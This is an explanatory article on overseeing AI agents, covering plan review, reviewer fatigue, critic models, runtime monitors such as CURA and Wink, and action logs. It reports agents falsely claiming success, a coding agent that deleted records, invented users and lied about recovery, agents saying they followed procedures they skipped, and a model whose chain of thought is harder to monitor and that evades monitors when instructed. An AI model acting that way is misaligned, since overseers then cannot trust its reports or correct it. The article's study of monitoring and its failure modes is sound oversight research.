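The second pass removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets more of the dangerous actions through. When it wrongly approves one, it has usually detected the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to check with the user.

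The refund order would probably get past such a classifier, because the classifier checks whether the user authorised an action, and the manager did. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison leaves out flawed orders, because a user who gives one has explicitly asked for the harmful action. Auto mode defends against agents that exceed their instructions, so its good results are only weak evidence that it would stop an agent from carrying out a bad order.

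Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may have rejected many of those plans because the agent had misunderstood what they wanted or because they had changed their minds, and nobody knows how many flawed plans they approved. Still, people evidently read plans more critically than single commands, so a manager with limited attention should probably focus on the plan.

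### How oversight can weaken the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to check the agent's safety while also trying to get a job done. The agent produces more text than he can read, so he takes shortcuts, such as assuming that a fluent plan is correct. He also does less of the work himself, so he loses the knowledge that would help him find mistakes. His next review is worse, and by then he may be supervising more agents.

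They also describe a feedback loop in which training on users' approvals could make the agents worse. Developers often treat approval as evidence that an agent did well, and may train later versions on it. For example, one agent might write a refund plan with a paragraph asking about 300 strange orders, while another writes the same plan without the paragraph. A tired manager approves the short plan in five seconds and sends the long one back. Training on her decisions would favour plans that don't mention strange orders, and she would find those even easier to approve without thinking. This would happen even if no developer wanted it, as long as training rewards approval and approval no longer depends on whether the plan is good.

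Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and don't show it happening in any product. Their evidence that people lose skills is also indirect. Some of it comes from students, people writing essays with a chatbot, and programmers' accounts of how dull it is to supervise a coding agent. A supervisor plausibly reads the fiftieth request less carefully than the first, but it is much less certain that a year of supervising agents lastingly damages a person's judgement.

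### Making reviewers think

Most of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues collect deliberately add friction. In one, the reviewer records her own view before she sees the agent's. The manager might write that she expects about 600 refunds, mostly for parcels a few days late. If the plan then lists 1,000, including 300 for parcels three months late, she has a reason to look further. If she saw the agent's figure first, she might simply accept it.

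Reasoning probes are questions that appear when a manager is about to approve a plan, such as "What assumption does this approval depend on?" A good answer here would be that the due dates are right. But a manager who sees the same question every day will soon have a standard answer, so probes should be rare and specific to the plan.

With batch review, the agent presents a whole unit of work at once instead of asking about each action. This saves time and can also reveal a pattern, such as 300 refunds for newly released games, that a reviewer could miss when looking at a single $50 refund.

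Employers can also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, and offer a break or more training to a reviewer who misses one. Employers shouldn't read much into a single miss, because even a good reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors has about a two-in-three chance of missing at least one of five (1 − 0.8⁵). Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An employer can reduce this risk by planting few errors and telling staff about the practice, though telling them also makes reviewers watch for plants. The errors must never take effect. Anthropic ensured this by changing only the text that its testers saw.

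Finally, employers can separate roles so that the person who approves a plan doesn't benefit if it goes ahead. They can reward thorough reviews instead of the number of plans approved, which would also reduce the conflict that Huang and colleagues describe.

These remedies come mainly from earlier research on automation and on people who take advice from AI. In that research, making people think for themselves first could reduce overreliance on the AI, but they may like such systems less. Mitchell and colleagues present two ideas as new and untested: tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and checking whether an agent's writing gets smoother as its reviewer tires. They don't report trials of any of the remedies on agents' plans. Anthropic's experiment, which planted one error per session, comes closest to such a trial. It showed that planted errors can measure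 inattention, but it did not show that they reduce it.

This friction takes time, so the amount should depend on the stakes, much as the rule for handing back decisions weighs the harm of a mistake against the effort of a review. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends stricter control over actions that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade or an email to a customer, than over drafts. It also asks how many agents one expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many errors. There is probably no general answer, because a person who can check 20 simple refund lists a day may manage only two changes to a payroll system.

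### Objections to the fatigue argument

People learned to use search engines sensibly, and they may learn to supervise agents too. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives users pages to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adapt. That difference is real and suggests that adapting will be hard, but people may still manage it, and complaints from the first few years are too early to show whether they will.

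Better tools might also solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their remedies are tools. But they point out that explanations can be wrong, that users seldom study them, and that no interface can relieve a reviewer's fatigue. For the refund order, though, a table of the ten longest delays might be enough, because the manager could read it in a few seconds, even late in the afternoon.

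The most ambitious objection is that well-trained agents won't need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has built such agents, and that training on the preferences of inattentive users could make agents worse. Flawed plans are a further reason for supervision, because an agent could share all the manager's values and carry out instructions perfectly, and still not know that a game paid for in March came out in June.

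### Models as critics

A model could read every plan because it doesn't get bored. In the simplest version, the supervisor asks the agent to criticise its own plan, or gives the plan to a second model and tells it to find faults.

A critic can only find the faults it looks for. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) prints the instructions for a model that criticises its own plan. For each action, the model checks whether the necessary conditions hold and works out what the action would change. It then judges whether the plan is correct, wrong or fails to reach the goal. This is a sensible way to find a missing step, but the refund plan would pass because every step is possible and the plan reaches its given goal of refunding all orders that the system counts as late.

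Measured gains from plan critics are few and small. In *From Intent to Execution* (2026), a critic reviews a plan that divides work among several agents. On one set of everyday tasks, adding the critic raised the similarity between the planned and the correct order of steps from 0.8956 to 0.9034, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The critic could change the order of the agents but not choose different ones, so it had little chance to question the plan as a whole.

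*CAST* (2026) trains a small critic to check an agent's actions one at a time. The table compares a pair of such models, an agent and a critic of 8 billion parameters each, with a single larger model, Q3-32B, on simulated customer-service tasks:

| Tasks | Solved on average: Q3-32B | Solved on average: agent and critic | Solved in all four attempts: Q3-32B | Solved in all four attempts: agent and critic |
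|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 33.0% | 29.8% | 8.2% | 13.0% |
| Airline | 29.6% | 20.5% | 15.2% | 12.0% |
| Telecom | 36.1% | 38.9% | 16.7% | 27.8% |
| Telehealth | 28.0% | 32.5% | 6.0% | 25.0% |

The pair was more consistent on three of the four sets, but solved fewer retail and airline tasks on average. The smaller agent had also been trained differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the critic.

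None of these figures measures how many of a supervisor's own bad plans a critic would catch, or how many good ones it would reject. A critic told to find faults may reject good and bad plans alike.

### Shared errors and conformity

A second critic adds less than it seems to if both make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of two critics misses a share *m* of flawed plans. The chance that both miss the same one is

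*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 30% and their misses are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), both will miss 9%. At a correlation of 0.5 they will both miss 19.5%, and if they always miss the same plans, the second critic adds nothing.

A second critic model from another developer may catch errors that the first one misses, which is the main reason to use one. But developers train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, and both critics read the same plan. If the plan wrongly lists pre-orders as late and neither critic can look up the release date, both may accept the error.

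When critics disagree, many systems use another model to weigh their reports. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well eight models do this. In one test, a model acting as area chair for a scientific conference read a paper, the authors' reply and four reviews, and recommended accepting or rejecting the paper. A second copy of the model, acting as program chair, saw the same material and the recommendation, and made the decision. The researchers wrote three vague reviews that opposed the conference's real decision and one detailed review that supported it.

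The models followed the vague majority in 48% of decisions on average, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. Some of this was not conformity, because models that saw only the paper also disagreed with the conference in 31% of cases, and the conference may have been wrong in some of them. The reviews therefore account for about 17 percentage points on average. Their effect was 47 points for GLM-5.3, and they had none on Claude Opus 5.

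Instructions to decide independently and not to count votes reduced the average from 48% to 28%. They also made the models less likely to agree with a detailed majority that sided with the conference, from 99% to 91%. The second chair hardly served as a check. Without the extra instructions, it made the decision the first chair recommended in 933 of 944 cases.

The models did much better with facts they could look up. In a second test, they wrote rulings on real United States Supreme Court cases after the researchers inserted a false procedural fact into one lawyer's argument. The correct fact was in the case record, and only 2.9% of rulings repeated the false one. But only 9% of rulings pointed out the lawyer's error, or 25% when the instructions spelled out the judge's duties. As with the customer-service agents that recognised a bad idea and kept quiet, the result was usually right, but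 the person who had made the mistake would not have learned of it.

A third test had the models write parliamentary reports from witnesses' evidence. In 47% of the cases where they cited a claim under study, they left out both limits the witness had placed on it. With the extra instructions, the rate was 33%. The exact rates are doubtful because human annotators disagreed widely about what counts as leaving out a limit. A manager could still lose a warning this way. For example, a critic might write that a plan is safe if the list contains no pre-orders, and the model that summarizes the review for her might leave out that condition.

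Xie and colleagues tested report handling, not plan review, but other experiments they cite suggest the same conclusion. In one, simulated colleagues talked models out of right answers more easily than out of wrong ones. In another, misleading cues from other models led a majority-vote panel to raise a false alarm about every harmless item.

Critics should therefore do better when they have facts to check and don't see each other's opinions. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) describes a critic of this kind. It works in a copy of the agent's environment and is told to stop pursuing the task, check the work against the live application and change nothing. For the refund order, such a critic could open the pre-orders and look up when the games came out. It would also need to know why the manager gave the order. If she tells it that she wants to win back customers whose parcels were late, it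 can search the list for customers who had no late parcel.

### Approving one's own plan

In most products, the person who approves the agent's plan is the person who gave the order. She knows what she meant, so she can catch the agent's misunderstandings fairly well, but she is bad at catching mistakes in her own order. The manager who ordered the refunds without thinking of pre-orders approves the plan because she still hasn't thought of them. She has already decided that the rule is good, she wants the refunds to go out today, and the agent's confident prose may make her surer.

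Her approval would then be as uninformative as the silence of an agent that never objects, even though she could honestly tell her boss that a human had reviewed every plan.

A trial run or a list of extreme cases helps because it shows her something she didn't know when she gave the order. Otherwise she needs another reviewer, preferably someone who handles the orders and gains nothing from the refunds. The clerk who packs the pre-orders would be a good choice, unless he is afraid to tell her she is wrong. Tomašev and colleagues note that in aviation and medicine a large gap in authority can stop junior staff from voicing concerns. If the clerk approves whatever his manager sends him, his review delays the plan without producing any objections.

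## Monitoring agents while they work

If nobody notices the pre-orders in the plan, the next chance to catch them comes when the agent starts to pay. A runtime monitor is software that watches an agent while it works and raises an alert or blocks an action. For example, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode allows or blocks each action just before it happens. Other monitors follow the whole run and look for signs that it is going wrong.

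### How a monitor decides to raise an alarm

A monitor can read the agent's actions, the tool results and, if the developer provides it, the chain of thought. It can also check the outcome, for example by looking at what has left the shop's account.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of the 361 tasks it attempted. It ended 64 of those failures by claiming success, so a supervisor who relied on its reports would have missed them.

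At each step, CURA reads the screenshot, the action and the agent's reasoning, along with how long the step took and how much text the agent wrote. It turns these into six signals. One is how often the agent has recently written phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles". Another is how much the step differs from steps in successful runs. CURA combines the signals into a score, *S*, which is higher for more worrying steps. One odd step proves little, so the monitor keeps a running total:

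*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − 0.5).

At each step, the monitor adds the step's score to a running total and subtracts 0.5. Three steps in a row that score 1.5 take the total from 0 to 3, and three ordinary steps that score 0 then bring it to 1.5. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Kumar and colleagues set the alarm threshold using only successful runs, so that at most about 10% of successful runs would trigger an alarm. At this threshold, CURA caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and gave a false alarm in 6.6% of the successful runs. After an alarm, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, wrote a new plan, and the number of completed tasks rose from 290 to 305. Kumar and colleagues also credit the alarms with rescuing 23 failed runs. But elsewhere they report 23 as the gain from sending the stronger model exactly the runs that failed, which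 would require knowing the results in advance.

The limit on false alarms holds only for work similar to the runs used to set the threshold, so an organization would have to set its own threshold. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) likewise reports that its monitor needs recalibrating for every new deployment.

CURA mostly detects agents that are struggling. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones, and once a run had ended, the amount of text the agent had written identified failures almost as well as all of CURA's signals combined. The refund run would look healthy because it repeated the same short step 1,000 times without errors. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that CURA is weak on quick, quiet failures and doesn't resolve errors in what the agent believes.

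### Faithful work on a bad order

A monitor has to compare the agent's work with something, and this determines which mistakes it can find. If it compares each action with the manager's instruction, it will catch a customer who gets two refunds for one order. It will pass all 300 pre-order refunds, because each one follows the instruction. To catch those, it has to check the outcome or the assumptions behind the order:

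| What the monitor compares | Customer refunded twice | Pre-order refunded |
|---|---|---|
| Each refund with the instruction | Caught | Missed |
| The agent's report with the payment records | Caught, if the report leaves out the second payment | Missed |
| Refunds for each type of product with the usual pattern | Probably missed | Caught |
| The delivery date with the date promised to the customer | Missed | Caught |

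Checking the agent's report against the records helps in other cases, where the report is false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations and found 616 in which the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as processing a refund. The best language model judge scored only 0.64 at spotting these false claims, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1, because the judges tended to trust confident wording. A simple classifier based on word patterns scored about 0.83. But the refund agent's report is true, so the records would confirm it.

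Advani also found that false claims made up 45% to 48% of failures on the airline and retail tasks but only 3% on the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. That ability to check may explain the difference, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one set of tasks allowed it. It seems plausible, since a customer whose phone still doesn't work will usually complain, while one who gets an unexpected $50 for a video game probably won't.

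The shop could watch for a sudden rise in refunds on pre-orders instead. Suppose pre-orders normally make up 5% of its refunds, and the monitor raises an alert if they make up at least ten of any batch of 50. About one ordinary batch in 6,000 would trigger the alert by chance. During the manager's refund run, 30% of the refunds go to pre-orders, so the first batch would include about 15 and would have about a 96% chance of triggering the alert. By then the shop would have lost about $750 instead of $15,000.

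A monitor that tracked only the total would also raise an alert, but the manager would probably dismiss it because she had just ordered 1,000 refunds. She would learn something new from the breakdown by product. Someone still has to set up that breakdown, but they don't need to foresee this particular mistake. They could have the monitor break refunds down by product, age of order and region, though each extra breakdown adds some false alarms.

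Checking an assumption can catch a mistake even sooner. A monitor that compared each delivery with the date the shop had promised would stop the first pre-order refund. But someone would have to suspect that the system's due dates were wrong to write that check. The agent that Kumar and colleagues studied used a more general check. It inspected the computer before changing anything, and refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks without refusing any possible ones. The refund order would pass this check because it is possible to carry out.

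### Wink, Meta's monitor for coding agents

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that Meta tested on its engineers' coding agents. They read hundreds of runs that engineers had marked "Dislike" and sorted the problems into three categories. "Specification drift" means that the agent departs from the user's request, by ignoring an instruction or making a change nobody asked for. "Reasoning problems" are mainly endless loops, such as reading the same file over and over. "Tool call failures" occur when an agent keeps using a tool wrongly.

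A language model then looked for these problems in about 42,900 runs and found at least one in 29.2% of them. Agents failed to follow instructions in 16.0% of runs, repeatedly misused tools in 14.0%, made unrequested changes in 6.6% and got stuck in loops in 5.2%.

Every few steps, Wink sends the record of the run so far to a second model. If that model finds a problem, it writes guidance for the agent, such as to stop rereading a file and use the copy it already has. Wink inserts this guidance into the agent's conversation, where the engineer doesn't see it.

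The agent keeps working while it waits for guidance. This suits code, which an engineer can usually change back, but would be riskier with refunds. In Advani's study, a language model took about four seconds to judge a conversation, while a simple classifier took about a thousandth of a second. An agent that paid ten refunds a second would pay another 40 customers before the slower monitor finished.

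After a single intervention, 90.9% of agents recovered, and in runs that needed several, 79.1% did. These figures probably overstate Wink's effect. A language model judged each recovery from the agent's next 15 steps. It counted agents as recovered if they had stopped misbehaving and were making progress, even if the finished code was wrong. Some agents would also have recovered without help, as Nanda and colleagues noticed when guidance arrived late.

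Their controlled tests show smaller gains. Wink found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks when it only watched, and in 15.1% when it also gave guidance. In a 15-day trial, failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07% of all tool calls, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session. In a sample of agents that hadn't recovered, 37% had ignored the guidance.

Wink could make matters worse if the user's order is flawed. Its definition of drift covers "any deviation from the original user requirements", so a refund agent that held back the pre-orders would be misbehaving, and the monitor might tell it to start paying again. Nanda and colleagues also report that guidance sometimes led an agent to stop and consult the user. They accept that these interventions were justified but call the extra turns "not ideal", whereas the refund manager would welcome such an interruption.

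### How many alerts are real

Harmful actions are usually rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |

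About 8% of the alerts are real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the reviewer spends about nine hours finding nine harmful actions. The review is worth doing if each harmful action would have cost $5,000, but not if each is a mistaken $50 refund. Cutting the rate of false flags from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 90 useless alerts, while catching the tenth harmful action would add one useful alert.

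Published accuracy figures can therefore mislead a buyer whose agents fail less often than those in the test. About 7% of the conversations in Advani's test contained false claims. When the classifier flagged 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false claims, and half of its flags were correct. If only 0.7% of conversations contained false claims and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

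Long runs cause a similar problem. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, a faultless run of 100 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). CURA avoids this by limiting false alarms per run instead of per step.

Following a cheap check with a more thorough one, as auto mode does, can reduce the number of alerts. If the thorough check dismissed 95% of the 100 false alerts and kept 90% of the nine real ones, the reviewer would receive about 13 alerts, eight of them real. Running the thorough check only on what the first check flags also saves money, which is why *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* uses a language model as a judge only at the second stage.

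*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a check that takes a median of seven millionths of a second per run, but is useful for only one kind of failure, errors when the agent runs a tool. Another part of the same monitor, which looked for suspicious numbers, did worse than chance, partly because it counted list numbering and parts of dates as claims.

In the refund run, unlike in the example, 300 of the 1,000 actions are harmful, all for the same reason. A monitor that could detect mistaken pre-order refunds, with the same error rates as before, would raise 270 real alerts and seven false ones. It should combine these alerts into a single message, since the manager needs to read about the problem only once.

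### Scaling monitoring to the stakes

Monitoring everything closely would be expensive, so organisations have to choose what to watch most closely. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes a way to decide. The nonprofit Partnership on AI published the paper in September 2025, with authors from universities, civil society groups and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or escalates to a person.

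How much monitoring an agent needs depends, in this proposal, on the stakes, on whether anyone can undo its actions, and on its "affordances", meaning what its design allows it to do. Partnership on AI gives examples of each:

| | More monitoring | Less monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Using sensitive financial data, affecting people's health, altering critical code | Scheduling, summarising, writing a short biography |
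| Reversibility | Making payments, deleting data, sending messages | Working in a test environment |
| Affordances | Choosing and combining its own tools, remembering earlier sessions | Following a fixed workflow with set tools |

No single check catches everything, so the proposal includes checks before an action, during it and across several steps. For the shop, a check before each payment could confirm that nobody has already refunded the order, and a check across steps could count refunds by product.

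Under this scheme, the shop should monitor the refund agent closely because it makes payments, even if it uses only one tool and a fixed list. But the shop would have to judge the stakes for the whole job, since a single $50 refund looks trivial. The scheme also doesn't specify what the monitor should compare the agent's work with. Partnership on AI writes of failures "to meet user goals", which is broad enough to include failures caused by a flawed order. Still, a shop could monitor its agent in every way the table suggests and check only whether it followed instructions.

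Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026), which shares an author with that warning, argues that mature tools for monitoring agents at scale don't yet exist. Businesses have to pay to record what agents do, detect failures and have experts review the alerts. In cybersecurity, which has had decades to solve similar problems, analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of staff in security centres experience burnout.

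Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring an agent that runs compliance checks on loans more closely than one that summarises meetings. They also cite evidence that checking in two stages saves money. Anthropic cut the extra computation needed to screen its models' output with classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one on the small share that the first check flagged.

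Some people would rather restrict what agents can do than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions depend on someone predicting the failures, and that monitoring is meant to catch the ones nobody predicted. This is only partly right, because someone also has to decide what a monitor measures, and some restrictions limit the damage from unforeseen mistakes. If the agent couldn't pay out more than $2,000 a day without approval, the shop's losses on the first day would be small whatever was wrong with the order.

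Random checks by people can also catch problems a monitor isn't designed to detect. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends automated alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls, repeated failed steps and odd reasoning. It also recommends that experts in the work regularly read a sample of runs. In the shop, this could be the refund clerk, who would notice a pre-order without being told to look for one.

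### Doubts in the chain of thought

An agent may note a problem in its chain of thought but never tell the user, as the Gemini models often did in XYEval. A monitor that read the chain of thought could alert the user. If the refund agent wrote "these look like pre-orders, but the rule covers them", the manager would learn what was wrong and why, much as she would from the clerk. Nobody would need to know how many pre-orders the shop usually refunds.

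Kumar and colleagues found many doubts of this general kind. One agent wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then reported that it had finished. Phrases suggesting trouble or a change of approach appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs (83%) and 131 of the 290 successful ones (45%). The ratio of these percentages is less than two to one, compared with six to one for the clerks in the earlier example. A run with such a phrase had a 31% chance of failing, against 7% for a run without one and 20% overall.

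CURA searches for 16 fixed patterns of words. A language model that read for meaning might do better, but it would also need to separate an agent's doubts about its own work from its doubts about the order. A supervisor who reads "The drag and drop still isn't working", for example, learns nothing about whether the plan was sensible.

If the agent never notices the pre-orders, its chain of thought will contain no doubts for a monitor to find. An agent can also use its reasoning to justify a mistake. Qwen3-Max-Thinking claimed success in 79% of its failures, the highest rate among the models Advani studied. In those runs, it explained why the action should have worked without checking whether it had. A monitor might believe such an explanation, which is the danger Anthropic guarded against in auto mode. It may be safest to let doubts in the chain of thought raise an alert, but never to let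 confident reasoning cancel one.

Training can also make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research finding that a model trained to satisfy a monitor of its reasoning can learn to obscure that reasoning. If a developer penalised an agent for expressing doubts because they slowed it down, the agent might have just as many doubts but write less about them.

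Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September, partly supports that description. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, as an extra safeguard in addition to the model's training. But it also reports that Astra has lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its chain of thought. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model card, as quoted by The Stack, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

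According to Fortune (2026), part of Astra's reasoning also isn't in ordinary language, because of a change in the model's design. Pachocki and several colleagues criticised the publication that first reported this for causing undue alarm, and said OpenAI had limited the use of the new design.

OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to, and OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. These results don't show that a refund agent would hide its doubts, since nobody has told it to. But a monitor can't read a doubt that the agent never puts into words, even if the agent isn't trying to hide it. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. A count of refunds by product doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, so it would work equally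 well with Astra or any other model.

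## Keeping logs that show what the agent did and doubted

Suppose no monitor catches the pre-orders, and the accounts department finds the $15,000 loss at the end of the month. It is too late to warn the manager, but an action log, which the system around the agent keeps of what the agent did, can help her find out whether there was a reason for a warning and whether the agent had seen it. If the log shows that the agent never opened a product page, she can tell the next agent to open them. If it shows that the agent read that the game came out in June and paid anyway, she needs different instructions or a different agent.

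A supervisor who wants to know what a clerk did has to rely on his memory and his willingness to tell her. Kolt points out that developers can design agents to record their own activities in detail, which arguably makes agents' actions easier to inspect than people's.

### One refund in the log

A log entry for one of the pre-orders might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
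| Instruction | Manager, 1 July, 09:02: "Refund all deliveries that came more than two days late" | System |
| Assumption | The due date in the order table is the date the shop promised the customer | Agent |
| Evidence against it | The product page gives a release date of 12 June, and the game arrived that day | Agent |
| Alternatives rejected | Ask the manager about pre-orders, or skip them. The rule covers all orders, so neither is necessary | Agent |
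| Action | Refund $50 on order 4417 (paid 12 March, due 17 March, delivered 12 June) | System |
| Authority | The manager's instruction and the refund permission on the agent's account, with no separate approval | System |
| Result | Payment provider confirmed the refund at 09:14:31 | System |

The system copies four of these fields from its own records, so they are reliable as long as the agent can't edit the log. The agent writes the other three, and a reader should treat them as claims. If the agent leaves "evidence against it" empty, it may have looked and found nothing, or it may not have looked. The system can help settle this by also recording every page the agent opens. If the agent opened the product page three seconds before it paid, it had the release date and either missed the problem or didn't report it.

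The entry for authority should identify a person and what that person agreed to. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, writes that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control" and asks for a named reviewer, the decisions that person may make and a route for passing problems on. Even a named approval can be uninformative. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, a student essay by Huang (2026), describes a hypothetical record with 47 approvals from a user and nothing about where the approved steps lead. If the manager had approved the refund plan, the log should therefore include what she saw at the time, because approving a list of steps is different from approving a table with ten parcels that were three months late.

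The entry for the instruction should also include the manager's purpose, so that someone reading the entry in August can see that this refund didn't serve that purpose.

### Why an agent's own report isn't enough

An agent's closing summary is easier to read than a log, but it can be false. Huang retells a case, first reported by Fortune, in which an investor was building software with a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, made up 4,000 users to cover the damage and falsely told him that he couldn't recover the data. The invented users might also have misled someone who checked only that the database contained records. A log of the agent's commands would have shown the deletion.

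An agent can also say that it followed a procedure when it didn't. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared agents' words with their tool calls in 2,031 sessions. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files, and the procedure under test was to open each file individually. They could also use a tool that processed all the files in one batch. Shin defines the compliance gap as

share of sessions in which the agent says it follows the procedure − share in which the log shows that it did.

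With the default wording, the models agreed to the procedure in at least 90% of sessions overall and followed it in none of 60. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed ten times out of ten, so its gap was 100 percentage points. Other wordings changed the results considerably. The table shows the percentage of files that each model opened individually:

| Model | Default ("check these files") | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" |
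|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 48% | 62% |

The phrase "check these files" doesn't rule out a batch tool, so the zeros may partly reflect an unclear request. When the wording did rule out a batch tool, four of the six models obeyed almost completely. A deadline, which might tempt a person to take shortcuts, made every model more careful than the default did, which suggests the models were reacting to small differences in wording. A single correction during the session fixed the problem in all 30 cases Shin tried, and in another experiment, removing the batch tool raised the share of files opened individually from 0% to 74.7%. All six models are now old, and Shin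 is the study's only author, so other researchers should repeat it with current agents.

Compliance also depended on the task. Models that had to find and mask personal data before analysing a document did so in only 4% of cases, even though they had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. When Shin asked them to record a reason for each decision, they did in 97% of cases. The refund agent would therefore probably fill in its three fields if the manager asked it to. However, the 97% figure doesn't measure whether the recorded reasons had anything to do with the models' decisions.

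Shin also tested whether people could detect the gap without the log. Nine volunteers read only what the agents had written and sorted 29 items into real, partial and false compliance. The agent had followed the procedure in 15 of them, but the majority recognised none of these. Random guessing would have got about five right, so the volunteers were probably too suspicious. A manager who reads only reports may likewise distrust an agent that did what she asked. In preliminary results, language models that read the same texts were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing.

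Shin argues that no reader, however clever, could reliably do this from text alone. The argument rests on a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If *B* is what the agent did, *Y* is its report and *f*(*Y*) is a reader's verdict on the report, then

*I*(*B*; *f*(*Y*)) ≤ *I*(*B*; *Y*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A verdict based only on the report can't contain more information about the agent's actions than the report does. If agents write "I checked all 50 files" whether or not they opened them, *I*(*B*; *Y*) is zero and careful reading is useless. But real reports may contain clues, such as a failure to mention an obvious error on page one of a file. Shin's proof excludes such clues by assuming that whatever the text fails to predict about the agent's behaviour is independent of the text. The theorem is a good reason to keep a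 log, but it doesn't prove that reports are worthless.

Suppose the shop manager had told the agent to open every order before refunding it. If the agent reported, "I reviewed all 1,000 orders", but the log showed one search of the order table followed by 1,000 payments, she would know that the agent had not done the review. Shin compares this with aviation, where investigators use both a recording of what the crew said and a record of what the aircraft did.

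### Records beyond the business

Others besides the shop could keep records. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes three ways for outsiders as well as users to learn who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them.

An agent identifier is a label attached to what an agent sends out. For example, a refund agent's requests to a payment company could carry a short header that marks them as coming from an agent and identifies which one. The header could link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's developer, its user, its permissions and the results of safety tests. If customers complained about a fraudulent agent, a regulator could use the identifier to find the company that runs it.

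Real-time monitoring, the second proposal, doesn't require anyone to store what the agent did. This suits businesses that worry about confidentiality, but leaves nothing to investigate later. Activity logs provide that record. Chan and colleagues suggest that both the company that runs the agent and the companies whose services it uses should keep them. If the shop's agent issued a refund, the log kept by the company running it would show how the agent reached that decision. The payment company's log would show only the refund, but the agent would have no access to it, so it could serve as a check on the first log.

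These measures work best when a company runs the agent for its users. A person who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer can avoid all three. To address this, Chan and colleagues discuss asking firms that rent out computing power to watch for large operations of this kind. Chan and colleagues present the measures as options that need more research, and they do not call for immediate adoption.

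Companies have since put parts of this into practice, for example in Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's monitoring of its newest model. Software for building agents already logged some actions in 2024. Identifiers need more coordination, because they are useful only if other companies, such as payment companies, can read them. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urged governments to support common standards for identifiers and to study agents' behaviour with developers.

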